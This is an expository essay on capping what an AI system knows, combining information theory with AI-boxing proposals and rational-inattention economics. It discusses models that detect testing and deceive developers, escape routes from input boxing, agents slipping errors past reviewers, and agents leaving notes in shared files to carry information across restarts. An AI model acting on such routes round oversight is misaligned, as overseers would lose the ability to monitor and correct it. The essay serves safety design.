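# Limiting what an AI system is told: information budgets and the rational inattention analogy

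## Background: the design idea and the information theory it uses

An information budget for an AI system is an upper limit on how much the system's inputs, or its actions, can reveal about a fact that the designer wants to keep from it. The fact might be whether the system is being tested or serving real users, or who those users are. A system cannot act on a fact it has no information about, so a designer who worries about what the system would do with the fact can withhold it.

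A software contractor who uses a coding assistant to repair a client's invoicing program needs to give it the code, the error message and perhaps some sample invoices, but not the client's name. If the contractor removes the name, the assistant cannot write worse code for one client than for another, and nobody can get the name from it. Removing the name does not stop an assistant from writing bad code for every client.

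Even with the name left out, the currency on the invoices, the language of the comments and the names of the variables are all evidence of whose program it is. A designer who cannot remove all of this evidence may still want to specify how much is acceptable, and information theory provides a unit for measuring it. Most of what follows needs only four symbols: S is the fact to keep back (the situation variable); C is the context, meaning everything the system receives while it runs; W is its trained weights; and A is the action it takes.

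### Where a system can hold information

Most current AI agents run on large language models. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts their memory into three kinds: parametric memory in the weights, working memory in the context window, and external storage that the model retrieves from.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold whatever the model learned. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that a model recalls this material without looking anything up. An operator may therefore have no retrieval to see or block. Stored memory is easier to monitor and control because it typically consists of what *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls "visible and editable discrete units", such as notes from earlier sessions, which an operator can read and delete. Those notes influence the model once software copies them into the context, so C covers them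 along with instructions, documents and the results of tool calls.

These stores also differ in how long they last. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a longer context window gives a model more room to work but doesn't store anything between sessions. Ending a session therefore clears the context but leaves the stored notes and the weights unchanged.

In practice, some information crosses these boundaries. A model caches intermediate results as it reads, and these can affect later output even after the original words have left the context window. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes these results as session-level memory. Removing the client's name from the context halfway through a session may therefore not remove its influence. Developers can also move material from the context into the weights permanently, by training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model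 that was given a particular prompt. Filtering the context then doesn't remove what the model learned from that prompt.

### Entropy, posteriors and mutual information

To say how much a hint reveals, one first needs a measure of how uncertain the system was without it. The standard one is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined as

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂ (1/p(s)),

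where p(s) is the probability that the fact has the value s and the sum runs over all its possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes/no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and a fact that is certain has an entropy of zero.

Suppose the contractor has four clients, who account for a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the work. The entropy of the client's identity is then 1.75 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain this number in *Information Theory* with an example that uses the same four probabilities. Someone who identifies the value by asking yes/no questions, starting with the most likely value, needs 1.75 questions on average, and no other strategy needs fewer.

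The probabilities before any hint arrives are the prior. A signal Y is anything whose value depends, even loosely, on S. On receiving it, an agent that reasons correctly updates the prior by Bayes' rule to a posterior, the probabilities of S given that signal. The mutual information between S and Y is the average fall in entropy:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y),

where H(S|Y) is the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the signals that might arrive. It is zero exactly when the signal and the fact are independent. An information budget on the context is the requirement that I(S;C) ≤ κ, for some number of bits κ that the designer picks.

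Here is a case with numbers. Let S be whether the system is under test, with even odds, and let the system receive a signal that is wrong 11% of the time, perhaps some telltale stiffness in the wording of the task. Before the signal the entropy is one bit. If the signal points to a test, the posterior is 89% for a test and 11% against, and its entropy is

0.89 log₂ (1/0.89) + 0.11 log₂ (1/0.11) ≈ 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 bits.

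By symmetry the same holds if the signal points the other way. The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.50, or half a bit.

Half a bit is a generous limit, because with this signal the system can guess its situation correctly 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To hold its accuracy to 60%, a designer would have to set κ at about 0.03 bits.

Mutual information depends on the prior as well as on the signal. If only one session in ten is a test, the same 11% signal carries about 0.2 bits. Mutual information is also an average, so a particular signal can leave an agent more uncertain than before. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate this with a statement that is true if either of two fair coins lands heads. Its probability is three quarters, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to one half and the entropy rises to one bit. If the first coin lands heads,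 the statement is certainly true and the entropy falls to zero. The average remaining entropy is half a bit, so the first coin carries 0.31 bits, even though seeing it makes the observer more uncertain half the time.

### Why reasoning cannot beat the budget

A cap on the context would be of little use if a clever enough system could reason its way past it. The data-processing inequality rules that out, on one condition. Suppose that S affects the action only by way of the context, so that for any given C the action has no further connection with S. The three then form a chain, S → C → A, and

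I(S;A) ≤ I(S;C).

The proof is short. The information that C and A together carry about S splits up in two ways:

I(S;C) + I(S;A|C) = I(S;A) + I(S;C|A).

I(S;A|C) is the information the action adds about S for somebody who already has the context. It is zero in a chain. The last term, I(S;C|A), cannot be negative, so I(S;A) ≤ I(S;C).

If the context C carries at most half a bit of information about S, whether the session is a test, then the system's actions also carry at most half a bit about S. This bound holds no matter how capable the system is or how long it deliberates, provided that C includes everything the system takes in. The results of a web search the system runs, for example, belong in C because they may carry new information about S.

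The condition also contains an assumption about the weights. Actions depend on W as well as on C, so the bound that holds in general is

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;C) + I(S;W|C).

The second term is zero if the weights carry no information about S beyond what the context already reveals. It can be positive even when the weights alone carry no information about S. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example with two independent fair coins, which applies here if one coin is S, the other is W, and C records only whether the two match. C and W each provide zero bits about S on their own, but together they determine S, which is one bit. Code names work in a similar way. "Project Heron" means nothing to a reader who has never seen the list of code names, but a model trained on the list can identify the client from the name.

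### Garbling and the Blackwell order

A designer can stay within a budget by adding noise. Suppose a second device takes the signal that is wrong 11% of the time and flips it 11% of the time, without looking at S. The result is wrong about 20% of the time and carries 0.29 bits about S instead of 0.50. A garbling of a signal is any signal produced this way, by randomly scrambling the original without separate access to S. By the data-processing inequality, a garbling never carries more bits about S than the original.

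Call the rule that fixes how likely each signal is, for each value of S, an information structure. Garbling a structure never makes it more useful for any decision, and this second property of garbling matters more to a designer who does not know the system's goals. The statistician David Blackwell proved the property in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He also proved the converse, that if one structure is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is a garbling of the first, but only for facts with two possible values. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a general proof, building on work by Sherman and Stein. In the resulting ranking, called the Blackwell order, one structure stands above another if the second is a garbling of the first.

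So a designer who garbles a signal knows it will be no more useful to the agent, whatever the agent's goals, at least when the agent faces a fixed decision on its own. Counting bits gives no such assurance, because the Blackwell order leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, the 11% signal and a signal that reveals the truth half the time and is otherwise blank both carry half a bit about a fact with even odds. The 11% signal is better for plain guessing, with 89% correct against 75%. It is also safer with a system that would misbehave only when at least 95% sure that nobody is testing it, because it never makes the system more than 89% sure. The other signal makes the system certain that nobody is testing it in a quarter of all sessions. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, and which is safer depends on what the system would do with them.

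A signal that carries more bits can be worth less to an agent. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a fact has three values, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent has two actions. One scores 1 if the value is 1, the other scores 1 if the value is 2, and neither scores anything if the value is 0. The agent can look at one of two signals, each with two equally likely readings.

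| | Bits carried | Posterior on 0, 1, 2 after one reading | Posterior after the other reading | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 0.31 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second signal | 0.66 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8 |

The second signal carries twice as much information as the first but earns the agent less, because much of that information concerns the value 0, where nothing is at stake. A designer who tried to restrict the agent by choosing the signal with fewer bits would therefore give it the more useful one.

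### The connection with economics

The economic theory of rational inattention, which grew out of work by Christopher Sims in 2003, assumes that people cannot process all the information available to them. Sims's original version imposed the same hard limit as an information budget, with mutual information no greater than κ. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews what follows from such limits, including an exact formula for how often an agent will take each action in each situation. That kind of formula would be valuable to someone trying to make an AI system safe.

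A safety designer can use the rational inattention analogy only if two conditions hold. Limited information must still make behaviour predictable when someone other than the agent chooses what the agent sees, and someone must be able to specify the limit for a trained system and enforce it.

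## Proposals to restrict what an AI system knows

Researchers have proposed withholding from AI systems nearly all knowledge of the world, all knowledge of people, or only knowledge of the methods developers use to check on a system. Some proposals keep the information out of training, so that it never reaches the weights, and others limit what the system receives or stores once it is running. Only one proposal, input boxing, states its limit in bits. It relies on a theorem about how much a controller can do with what it observes.

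### Starting from an almost empty learner

The oldest and most far-reaching of these proposals is Drexler's (2015) *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. Drexler assumes that AI systems have become able to improve themselves rapidly, that nobody can read what they contain, that commercial pressure guarantees people will use them, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. To find a low-risk way to use such systems in the meantime, Drexler proposes separating the ability to learn from the knowledge that learning produces.

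"MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of a system that can still do a given job. Developers would have the powerful, opaque system build another one, and would score the new system on how small it is and how well it performs after studying suitable teaching material. Anything the new system does not need for learning makes it larger, so the process tends to leave it out. For example, it would tend to leave out a dictionary, which takes up a lot of room and is easy to teach later. Without one, the system cannot work out the words by reasoning, since there is no logical reason to prefer English to Chinese. The process would also leave out most of history and biology, as well as plans for acting in the outside world, because such plans have to include particular facts about that world that do not help a system to learn.

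Developers would then use audited material to teach each copy of this learner one specialty. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft needs to know about structures, heat and airflow, but not language, politics or geophysics. Because the developers chose everything that went in, people can know roughly what the specialist contains without interpreting its internals.

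The tasks themselves could undo this restriction, since a long series of engineering requests reveals something about who is asking and what they are building. Drexler proposes restarting the specialist from the same saved state before each task, so that it carries nothing over from earlier tasks. Where keeping some earlier work is useful, the system can add finished designs to a catalogue in a compact technical form that leaves out everything else about the job.

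In Drexler's scheme, distillation and metering limit what the weights can hold, and restarts limit what the context and stored notes can carry from one task to the next. This makes the scheme unusually complete. A limit on the context alone can fail if the weights supply the missing information, as the code names example showed.

The aim is to produce very capable specialists, none of which knows enough about the world to plan large-scale action in it. Drexler does not regard this as a guarantee. Specialists joined into a larger system might do together what none could do alone, and it can be hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from what it is taught. Developers also have to start the distillation from a version that is capable but not yet dangerous, because a hostile system might hide things in the learner it builds.

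In 2015 Drexler could argue that machine learning already worked like this, with a compact learning program separate from the training data. Large language models have made the separation harder, because they get much of their ability to pick up new tasks from the same text that teaches them facts about people, companies and AI laboratories.

### Withholding knowledge of people and of safety methods

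A less drastic option is to let a system learn a great deal, but nothing about humans. Hubinger (2020) describes one such proposal, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals with tools to check that it is not representing anything else. A system that does not model human behaviour in detail should be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger adds that a model that must represent agents such as humans may be more likely to become an agent itself.

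Under this restriction, a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still design another model that thinks about the rest. Hubinger therefore also wants developers to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or to make sure that any such search stays within the immediate task.

STEM AI would also be of little use for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, because alignment work requires thinking about people. It might still be very valuable for problems like protein folding. But Hubinger warns that the technology it produced could make advanced AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned.

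Paul Christiano, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers withholding the same knowledge for another reason. Suppose developers train a system to read X-rays and have a doctor grade its answers. They want it to report what is on the scan, but on scans that the doctor habitually misreads, it gets better grades by predicting what the doctor will say. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. A system that knew very little about doctors would find such predictions difficult, so honest reporting might be easier to learn.

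Christiano thinks withholding information about people from an AI system probably isn't a good way to solve the problem. The system will still learn something about people from the objects they make, which show how they think and which concepts they find natural. It will also learn how people see the world from its training, because developers have to show it which answers people accept in order to teach it to answer questions. A budget of zero bits about human judgement would therefore rule out the training as well.

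Christiano's broader objection is that this is "security through obscurity", because it depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Christiano would prefer methods that work even when the system understands people and its own training well, with hiding information as a backup. The discussion below the post raises a difficulty with stating the restriction in bits. Mutual information is defined for quantities that could have come out differently, and nobody can repeat the training in a world where humans are different.

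A third group of facts concerns AI development itself. To deceive its developers reliably, a model needs to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, what its overseers look for, and how to tell a test from real use. If the developers inspect its internals, the model also benefits from knowing how those inspections work. Much of this information appears in a few research forums and in collections of machine-learning papers, which make up a small part of the text used to train large models. Some researchers therefore propose removing those sources before training. A model may get only one attempt at deception, and it would be less likely to succeed on that first attempt if it had never read them.

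This filtering limits a model's usefulness much less than STEM AI does, since the model can still learn about people and do most ordinary work. It mainly makes the model a poor assistant for safety research, because the model has never read the literature. Supporters of filtering suggest training and testing the filtered model first, then teaching it the missing research under close monitoring. Even then, they would withhold some information, such as the exact procedures for testing it. Filtering also protects against less than STEM AI does, because it does nothing to stop a model from manipulating its users. A capable model may also work out some of what the filter removed.

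### Input boxing

Boxing an AI system means isolating it so that it cannot freely affect the world. Most discussions of boxing concern outputs, such as what the system may send and which machines it may control. Input boxing instead limits what the system can find out.

The proposal allows for a system of unlimited intelligence, one that draws every conclusion its information supports. Such a system can still learn about the world only from what it started with, including its training, and from what reaches it later. Both are hard to restrict. Even a single low-resolution camera might pick up vibrations from voices in the next room, which a sufficiently clever system could decode.

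Suppose, though, that developers can restrict what a system knows. At time T the system holds I_T bits of information, which is what it started with, plus what it has received, minus what it has used up. It needs at least I_X bits about the outside world to bring about some outcome X there. If X is the way to escape that needs the least information, a system that holds fewer than I_X bits is boxed. The idea is attractive because neither quantity depends on how intelligent the system is.

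Supporters also suggest two milder versions. Developers could delay the system's information, say by 24 hours, which would make it much weaker at tasks that require fast reactions, such as exploiting the stock market. Or they could withhold only the facts that dangerous actions require. That would leave the system far more useful, but it would give up the guarantee that comes from limiting information of every kind.

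One weak point in the accounting is the idea that a system uses information up. A thermostat's temperature reading goes out of date once the heater has warmed the room, but a password still works after it is used, so the system's stock of lasting facts like this only grows.

The other is that mutual information is an average, so a system with fewer than I_X bits may be unable to achieve X reliably but can still achieve it some of the time. Suppose a safe has a random 50-bit combination, and a system receives one bit of information about it. If the signal always reveals the first bit of the combination, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to 1 in 2⁴⁹. A signal that reveals the whole combination in one session out of 50, and is otherwise blank, also carries one bit on average, but it lets the system open the safe in 2% of sessions, even though the system is supposed to need 50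 bits.

### How much a controller gains by looking

The theorem behind input boxing comes from control theory, where engineers distinguish controllers that act without measuring their surroundings, such as a heater on a timer, from controllers that respond to what they measure, such as a thermostat. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, calls the first kind blind and the second kind sighted. It compares blind controllers to earplugs, which reduce every sound without detecting any, and sighted controllers to noise-cancelling headphones, which detect incoming sound and produce its inverse.

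Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured what a controller achieves by how far it lowers the entropy of the system it acts on. They proved that each bit a controller gathers can lower that entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. Let E be the state of the environment before the controller acts, E′ the state afterwards, and A the action. Then

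H(E) − H(E′) ≤ Δ_blind + I(E;A),

where Δ_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof, which takes only a few lines. Suppose that a sighted controller has observed something and settled on action a. It is now in the same position as a blind controller that always takes action a, except that the starting distribution is the posterior for E given a. It therefore cannot lower the entropy of that posterior by more than Δ_blind. Averaged over actions, this means

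H(E′|A) ≥ H(E|A) − Δ_blind.

To somebody who does not know which action the controller took, the final state is at least as uncertain, so H(E′) ≥ H(E′|A). Putting the two together gives

H(E) − H(E′) ≤ H(E) − H(E|A) + Δ_blind = I(E;A) + Δ_blind.

The proof assumes a fixed set of actions with fixed effects, and a controller that observes once and acts once. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also restates the bound for a single action. Δ_blind is the maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the one the controller faces. The proof needs this maximum because an observation can leave the controller with a posterior distribution for which blind action works unusually well.

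A simple example is a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that tries to get it down by either flipping it or leaving it alone. A blind controller cannot reduce the switch's entropy, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown, so Δ_blind is zero. A controller that sees the switch perfectly gathers one bit, flips the switch when it is up, and removes the whole bit of entropy. If the controller instead gets the signal from the previous section, which is wrong 11% of the time and carries half a bit, the switch ends up in the wrong position 11% of the time. Its entropy is then half a bit, so the controller has removed half a bit, the most the bound allows. Touchette and Lloyd work through the same example for any error rate.

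An additional bit of information can give more than one bit of control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random five-digit binary string and a player enters another. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match and its own string otherwise. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible, and may see some of the computer's digits before choosing. A good strategy is to copy those digits and fill in the rest with ones.

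| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output (bits) | Total reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 |

The first digit is worth less than a tenth of a bit and the last is worth 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the total. Δ_blind is one bit in this game, because if the computer's string were always either 00000 or 11111, with even odds, a blind player could enter 11111 every time and always get 00000. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to six bits for a player who sees all five digits. The uneven pattern is a problem for a designer, because a system that already has most of a key gains far more from the next bit than a system that has none of it.

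### A short password and a long message

Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* asks a similar question with a different measure of control. Suppose a system receives a randomly chosen goal and then acts on the world. The better it pursues its goal, the more an onlooker can learn about that goal from the outcome. Wentworth counts this information as bits of optimization, and conjectures that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of optimization.

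The conjecture holds in simple cases like the switch, but Wentworth found that it fails in general. For example, a channel could carry a million-bit message but pass it on only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password gets through with probability 1 in 2⁵⁰, and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password conveys the whole message, so 50 bits of observation produce a million bits of optimization. Wentworth guesses that a single bit of observation can at most double the amount of optimization.

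The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, but it shows how little their bound may guarantee. Suppose a password protects a store of a million random bits, and anybody who enters it can wipe the store to zeros. A system that knows the password can lower the store's entropy by a million bits. The theorem allows this because Δ_blind covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind controller that happened to enter that password would wipe the store every time, so Δ_blind is at least a million bits. The 50 bits of observation barely raise the bound, which therefore offers no protection to a store whose only defence is a secret password.

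Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is useful only because it lets the system gather or unlock further information. The value of any piece of information when it arrives cannot exceed the information it contains plus what the system already knew. Input boxing also restricts the further information, so on this view the counterexample does not apply to a boxed system.

The reply is correct for many real break-ins. An intruder who steals one password typically uses it to read files, finds other passwords in them, and uses those to get into the next machine. A limit on what the intruder can read would stop this early.

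But it does not fit Wentworth's example, in which the sender observes the password, sends the message and receives nothing back. The million bits it sends come from the goal, which contains no information about the environment, so a limit on information about the environment does not cover them. In the version with the store, the system does not even need a long message, only the password and the wipe command.

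Knowing that command also takes information, and *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* tries to count how much. The post models the world as a string of bits, with rules that swap two bits if two others match. Describing one such rule requires the addresses of four bits. If each address takes 40 bits, a list of a million rules takes 160 million bits, far more than the system gains by using them. But if the rules follow a regular pattern, a short loop can describe them all in about 180 bits. The post concludes that a little knowledge can have enormous effects, but only where the world is already set up to allow it. Computer systems are set up this way, with passwords that unlock accounts and single commands that act on everything in them.

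### Acting over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly can learn from the results of its own actions. For example, a door might have a four-digit code (about 13.3 bits) and a keypad that shows a green light whenever someone enters the next digit correctly. Each attempt produces a yes or a no, which is at most one bit. An agent that tries the digits in turn needs at most nine attempts for each position, so it knows the whole code after at most 36. If the keypad reacted only to complete codes, the agent might need 9,999 attempts. A limit of one bit per step would allow either keypad, because each answer is within the limit.

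Touchette and Lloyd anticipated the problem in their 2004 paper. For a process that runs over time, they measure every quantity relative to what the controller has already done. The extra entropy a sighted controller can remove at each step is then at most the new information it gathers at that step. This information adds up over many steps, so a designer has to set one limit for the whole period during which the system can remember. Touchette and Lloyd left controllers that learn and adapt to later work.

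Restarting the system, as Drexler proposes, is one way to limit how long it accumulates information. This works only if the system cannot leave information for itself outside its own memory. An agent that can write to a shared file or choose a folder's name can pass a few bits to the next session, which can then add a few more. The information limit then has to cover anything the agent reads from places it could have written to.

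The reply to Wentworth is therefore also weaker over many steps. To block all follow-up information, developers would have to hide the results of the agent's actions from it. An agent that never learns whether its code ran or its search returned anything cannot do most of the jobs people want agents to do.

### Entropy and harm

Touchette and Lloyd chose entropy because a controller that cannot reduce it cannot hold a system in a particular state. They say that control takes more than reducing entropy, and mention applications meant to make a system less orderly. Entropy is a poor measure of harm in several ways.

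Entropy does not depend on which state the system ends up in. A safety valve that is certainly open and one that is certainly jammed shut both have an entropy of zero. Some harm also increases entropy. An agent that overwrites a hospital's records with random characters makes them less predictable, and it can do so without knowing anything about the patients. Other harm, such as switching off every machine on a network, reduces entropy but requires no observation. In the theorem, that kind of harm belongs to Δ_blind, which an information budget does not limit.

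A related result avoids the problem by dealing with outcomes directly. *Do-Divergence* compares an agent that acts on its observations O with a hypothetical blind agent that takes the same actions equally often, but without regard to O. The post proves that

D(informed ‖ blind) ≤ I(A;O),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the outcomes that the two agents produce. The original example is a tiny demon that sorts gas molecules into one half of a container by opening and closing a door. To sort n molecules completely, the demon's actions must carry at least n bits about what it has observed.

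The same inequality applies to any single event, so a designer can choose the event to be a specific harm. If the blind agent causes that harm with probability q, and the informed agent with probability p, then

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(A;O).

Suppose an agent is trying to slip an error past reviewers who check 99 of 100 files and skip one at random. With no information about which file they will skip, it succeeds 1% of the time. With a tenth of a bit about their choice, it can succeed at most about 6.5% of the time, however intelligent it is. For the safe with the 50-bit combination, one bit limits the success rate to about 2.3%, only slightly more than the 2% achieved with the mostly blank signal.

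This is close to what input boxing was meant to provide, except that it makes the harm unlikely rather than impossible. But the designer has to count everything that both influences the agent's actions and affects whether the harm occurs, and the inequality covers only one round of observing and acting. It also helps only with harms that a blind agent would rarely cause. If the reviewers checked only half of the files, the agent would succeed half the time even if it knew nothing about which files they chose.

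## Rational inattention: how limited information yields predictable choice

The bounds in the last section cap how often an agent can bring something about with a given amount of information, but the agent may succeed far less often or do something else altogether. Rational inattention gives exact frequencies, but only if we also assume that the agent pursues known payoffs and chooses which information to take in.

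### From a cap to a price

Prices, spending and other economic variables often react slowly to events. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, explained this by treating a person as a communication channel with finite capacity. The person's actions can depend on the state of the world only through that channel.

For a single choice, the problem looks like this. Let s be the state of the world, with prior p(s), and let u(a,s) be the payoff from action a in that state. The agent picks P(a|s), the probability of taking each action in each state, so as to maximise

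Σ p(s) P(a|s) u(a,s), subject to I(S;A) ≤ κ,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. S here stands for anything the agent would benefit from knowing, and not only for facts that somebody wants to keep from it.

The cap limits only how much the agent learns, so the agent can choose what to learn. A shopper limited to half a bit of information can use it to tell a terrible product from a good one and ignore the difference between two good ones.

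Much of the later work replaces the cap with a price. The agent may take in as much information as it likes, but gives up λ for each unit, so it maximises

Σ p(s) P(a|s) u(a,s) − λ I(S;A).

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the effort of using information vary with circumstances, because clearly organised information is easier to use. When using information takes no effort, the agent finds out which option is best.

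Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason for charging by the unit of mutual information. If the agent learns by asking yes/no questions and pays the same for each, the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information, as in the contractor example, where identifying one of the four clients took 1.75 questions on average.

In any one problem, a cap and a price can produce the same behaviour. If the cap is tight enough to matter, then at some price λ the agent would choose to take in exactly κ even without the cap. Economists call this λ the shadow price of the cap, and it measures how much the agent would gain from a slightly looser cap. If the stakes or the prior then change, the same cap and the same price lead to different behaviour.

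### Deriving the choice formula

Both versions above mention only states and actions. They can leave out signals because an agent penalized for acquiring information never wants two different signals that lead to the same action. Suppose a walker would take an umbrella whether the forecast was drizzle or storms. Replacing these two forecasts with a single forecast of "rain" leaves the walker's action and payoff unchanged, but it carries less information and so incurs a smaller penalty. The best strategy therefore has only one signal, and one posterior, for each action the agent ever takes. An observer who knows the action then knows everything the agent learned, and the amount of information the agent acquires is exactly I(S;A).

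It is easiest to derive the formula with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The information term is then

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) P(a|s) ln [P(a|s) / P(a)],

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, averaged over the states.

Suppose the agent takes action a slightly more often in state s. For each unit of added probability, its payoff in that state rises by u(a,s) and its information bill rises by λ ln [P(a|s)/P(a)]. (Differentiating also produces two constants, which cancel.) Since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, the agent can only take one action more often by taking another less often. At the best strategy no such shift helps, so the net gain must be the same for every action the agent uses. Call it m(s):

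u(a,s) − λ ln [P(a|s)/P(a)] = m(s).

Solving for P(a|s), and choosing m(s) so that the probabilities in each state add up to one, gives Matějka and McKay's formula:

P(a|s) = P(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ),

where b runs over all the available actions.

The agent starts from its overall habits, P(a), and shifts probability towards the actions with high utility in the actual state. When information is hard to acquire, the shift is slight and the agent mostly acts on this prior. The shift grows as information becomes easier to acquire, until the agent nearly always takes the best action.

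The habits are themselves part of the agent's strategy, so the formula is not finished until something fixes them. Averaging P(a|s) over the states has to give back P(a). For every action the agent ever takes, this means

Σ_s p(s) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ) = 1.

Each term in this sum is the posterior probability of one state, given that the agent takes action a, so the condition requires these probabilities to add up to one. For an action the agent never takes, the sum cannot exceed one. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the two conditions together are enough to identify the best strategy. More than one strategy can satisfy both conditions, for example when two options always have the same payoff and the agent can divide its choices between them in any way.

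If all the options look alike in advance, the agent has no reason to favour any of them, so the terms P(a) are equal and cancel. This leaves the multinomial logit model, which economists had long used to describe choices among products or ways of travelling. One older justification for that model assumed that people misjudge each option by a random error with a particular distribution, but nobody had a clear reason for choosing that distribution. Engh (2026) derives Matějka and McKay's results differently, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and extends them beyond finite lists of options.

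### A yes/no question at different stakes

Suppose the agent has to answer a yes/no question with even odds and earns 1 if it is right. By symmetry it answers "yes" half the time overall, and the formula gives its chance of being right as

exp(1/λ) / (exp(1/λ) + 1).

With a cap of half a bit, the agent is right 89% of the time, as with the 11% signal in the first section. An agent that instead loses λ in utility for each unit of information reaches the same accuracy if 1/λ = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09, so λ is about 0.48 per nat, or 0.33 per bit.

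Changing the reward separates the two agents:

| Reward for a right answer | Accuracy at λ = 0.48 | Bits taken in at that price | Accuracy with a half-bit cap | Shadow price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.17 | 89% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.50 | 89% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.89 | 89% | 0.96 |

When the reward doubles, the agent that trades reward for information gathers more of it and makes almost no mistakes. The capped agent would also benefit from more information but cannot get it, so its accuracy stays at 89% while the shadow price doubles.

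Changing the prior separates them even more. If the reward stays at 1 but the correct answer is "yes" 75% of the time, the agent that pays for information still looks until it is 89% sure of either answer. Its posteriors must average out to the prior, so it has to answer "yes" 82% of the time. It is then right in 97% of the cases where the correct answer is "yes" but only 64% of those where it is "no".

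If the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, this agent is already more than 89% sure before it looks, so it takes in no information and always answers "yes". It is wrong every time the answer is "no". The agent with the half-bit cap is never wrong, because an answer with nine-to-one odds has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the agent can learn it completely within the cap.

### What the formula predicts, and what it needs

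The formula predicts how often the agent will take each action in each state, given the payoffs, the prior and λ. It does not predict any single choice, because the agent's information is noisy and its mistakes are random.

An observer who sees only the choices cannot recover all three inputs. Payoffs enter the formula only after division by λ, which measures how hard information is to acquire, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ. An agent that answers accurately may therefore care a lot about being right, or may find the answer easy to look up.

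The habits P(a) also change with the agent's beliefs and with the list of options. A puzzle about buses, which the economist Gerard Debreu raised against the logit model in 1960, shows why this matters. A traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The ordinary logit model gives each of the three options one third, so the train's share falls from half to a third. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the two buses are equivalent treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

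Matějka and McKay then let the buses differ. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which is worth 1, or slow, which is worth 0. The train is always worth one half. All three options therefore have the same expected payoff, and only the correlation between the two buses' speeds varies.

If the speeds are independent, both buses are slow a quarter of the time, so a fully informed traveller would take the train on a quarter of all trips. With λ = 0.4, the formula gives about 15%. If the speeds have a correlation of −1/3, both buses are slow one time in six, but at the same λ the traveller never takes the train. One of the buses is usually fast, so the traveller does better to use limited attention to find out which one than to check whether both are slow. An observer who knew the odds for each option separately, but not how they vary together, would get these frequencies wrong.

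Adding an option can also make the agent more likely to choose an existing one. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 75% and state 2 a probability of 25%. A safe option always pays one half, and a risky option pays nothing in state 1 and 1 in state 2. When λ is 0.48, learning the state is not worth the cost, so the agent always takes the safe option. Now add a large bet that wins 5 in state 1 and loses 5 in state 2. The bet pays 2.5 on average without any information, but an agent that knows the state can avoid the loss and earn about 4. The gain far exceeds the cost of the information, so the agent learns the state. It then takes the bet in state 1 and the risky option in state 2, so it now chooses the risky option, which it never took before, about a quarter of the time.

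For a designer, this means that an agent's record with one set of tools may not predict how it will behave with a larger set, including how it will use the tools it already had. However, Matějka and McKay prove that raising an option's payoff, and changing nothing else, never makes the agent choose it less often. This holds only because the agent chooses its own information, and it can fail when somebody else chooses that information.

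### Laboratory tests of the general theory

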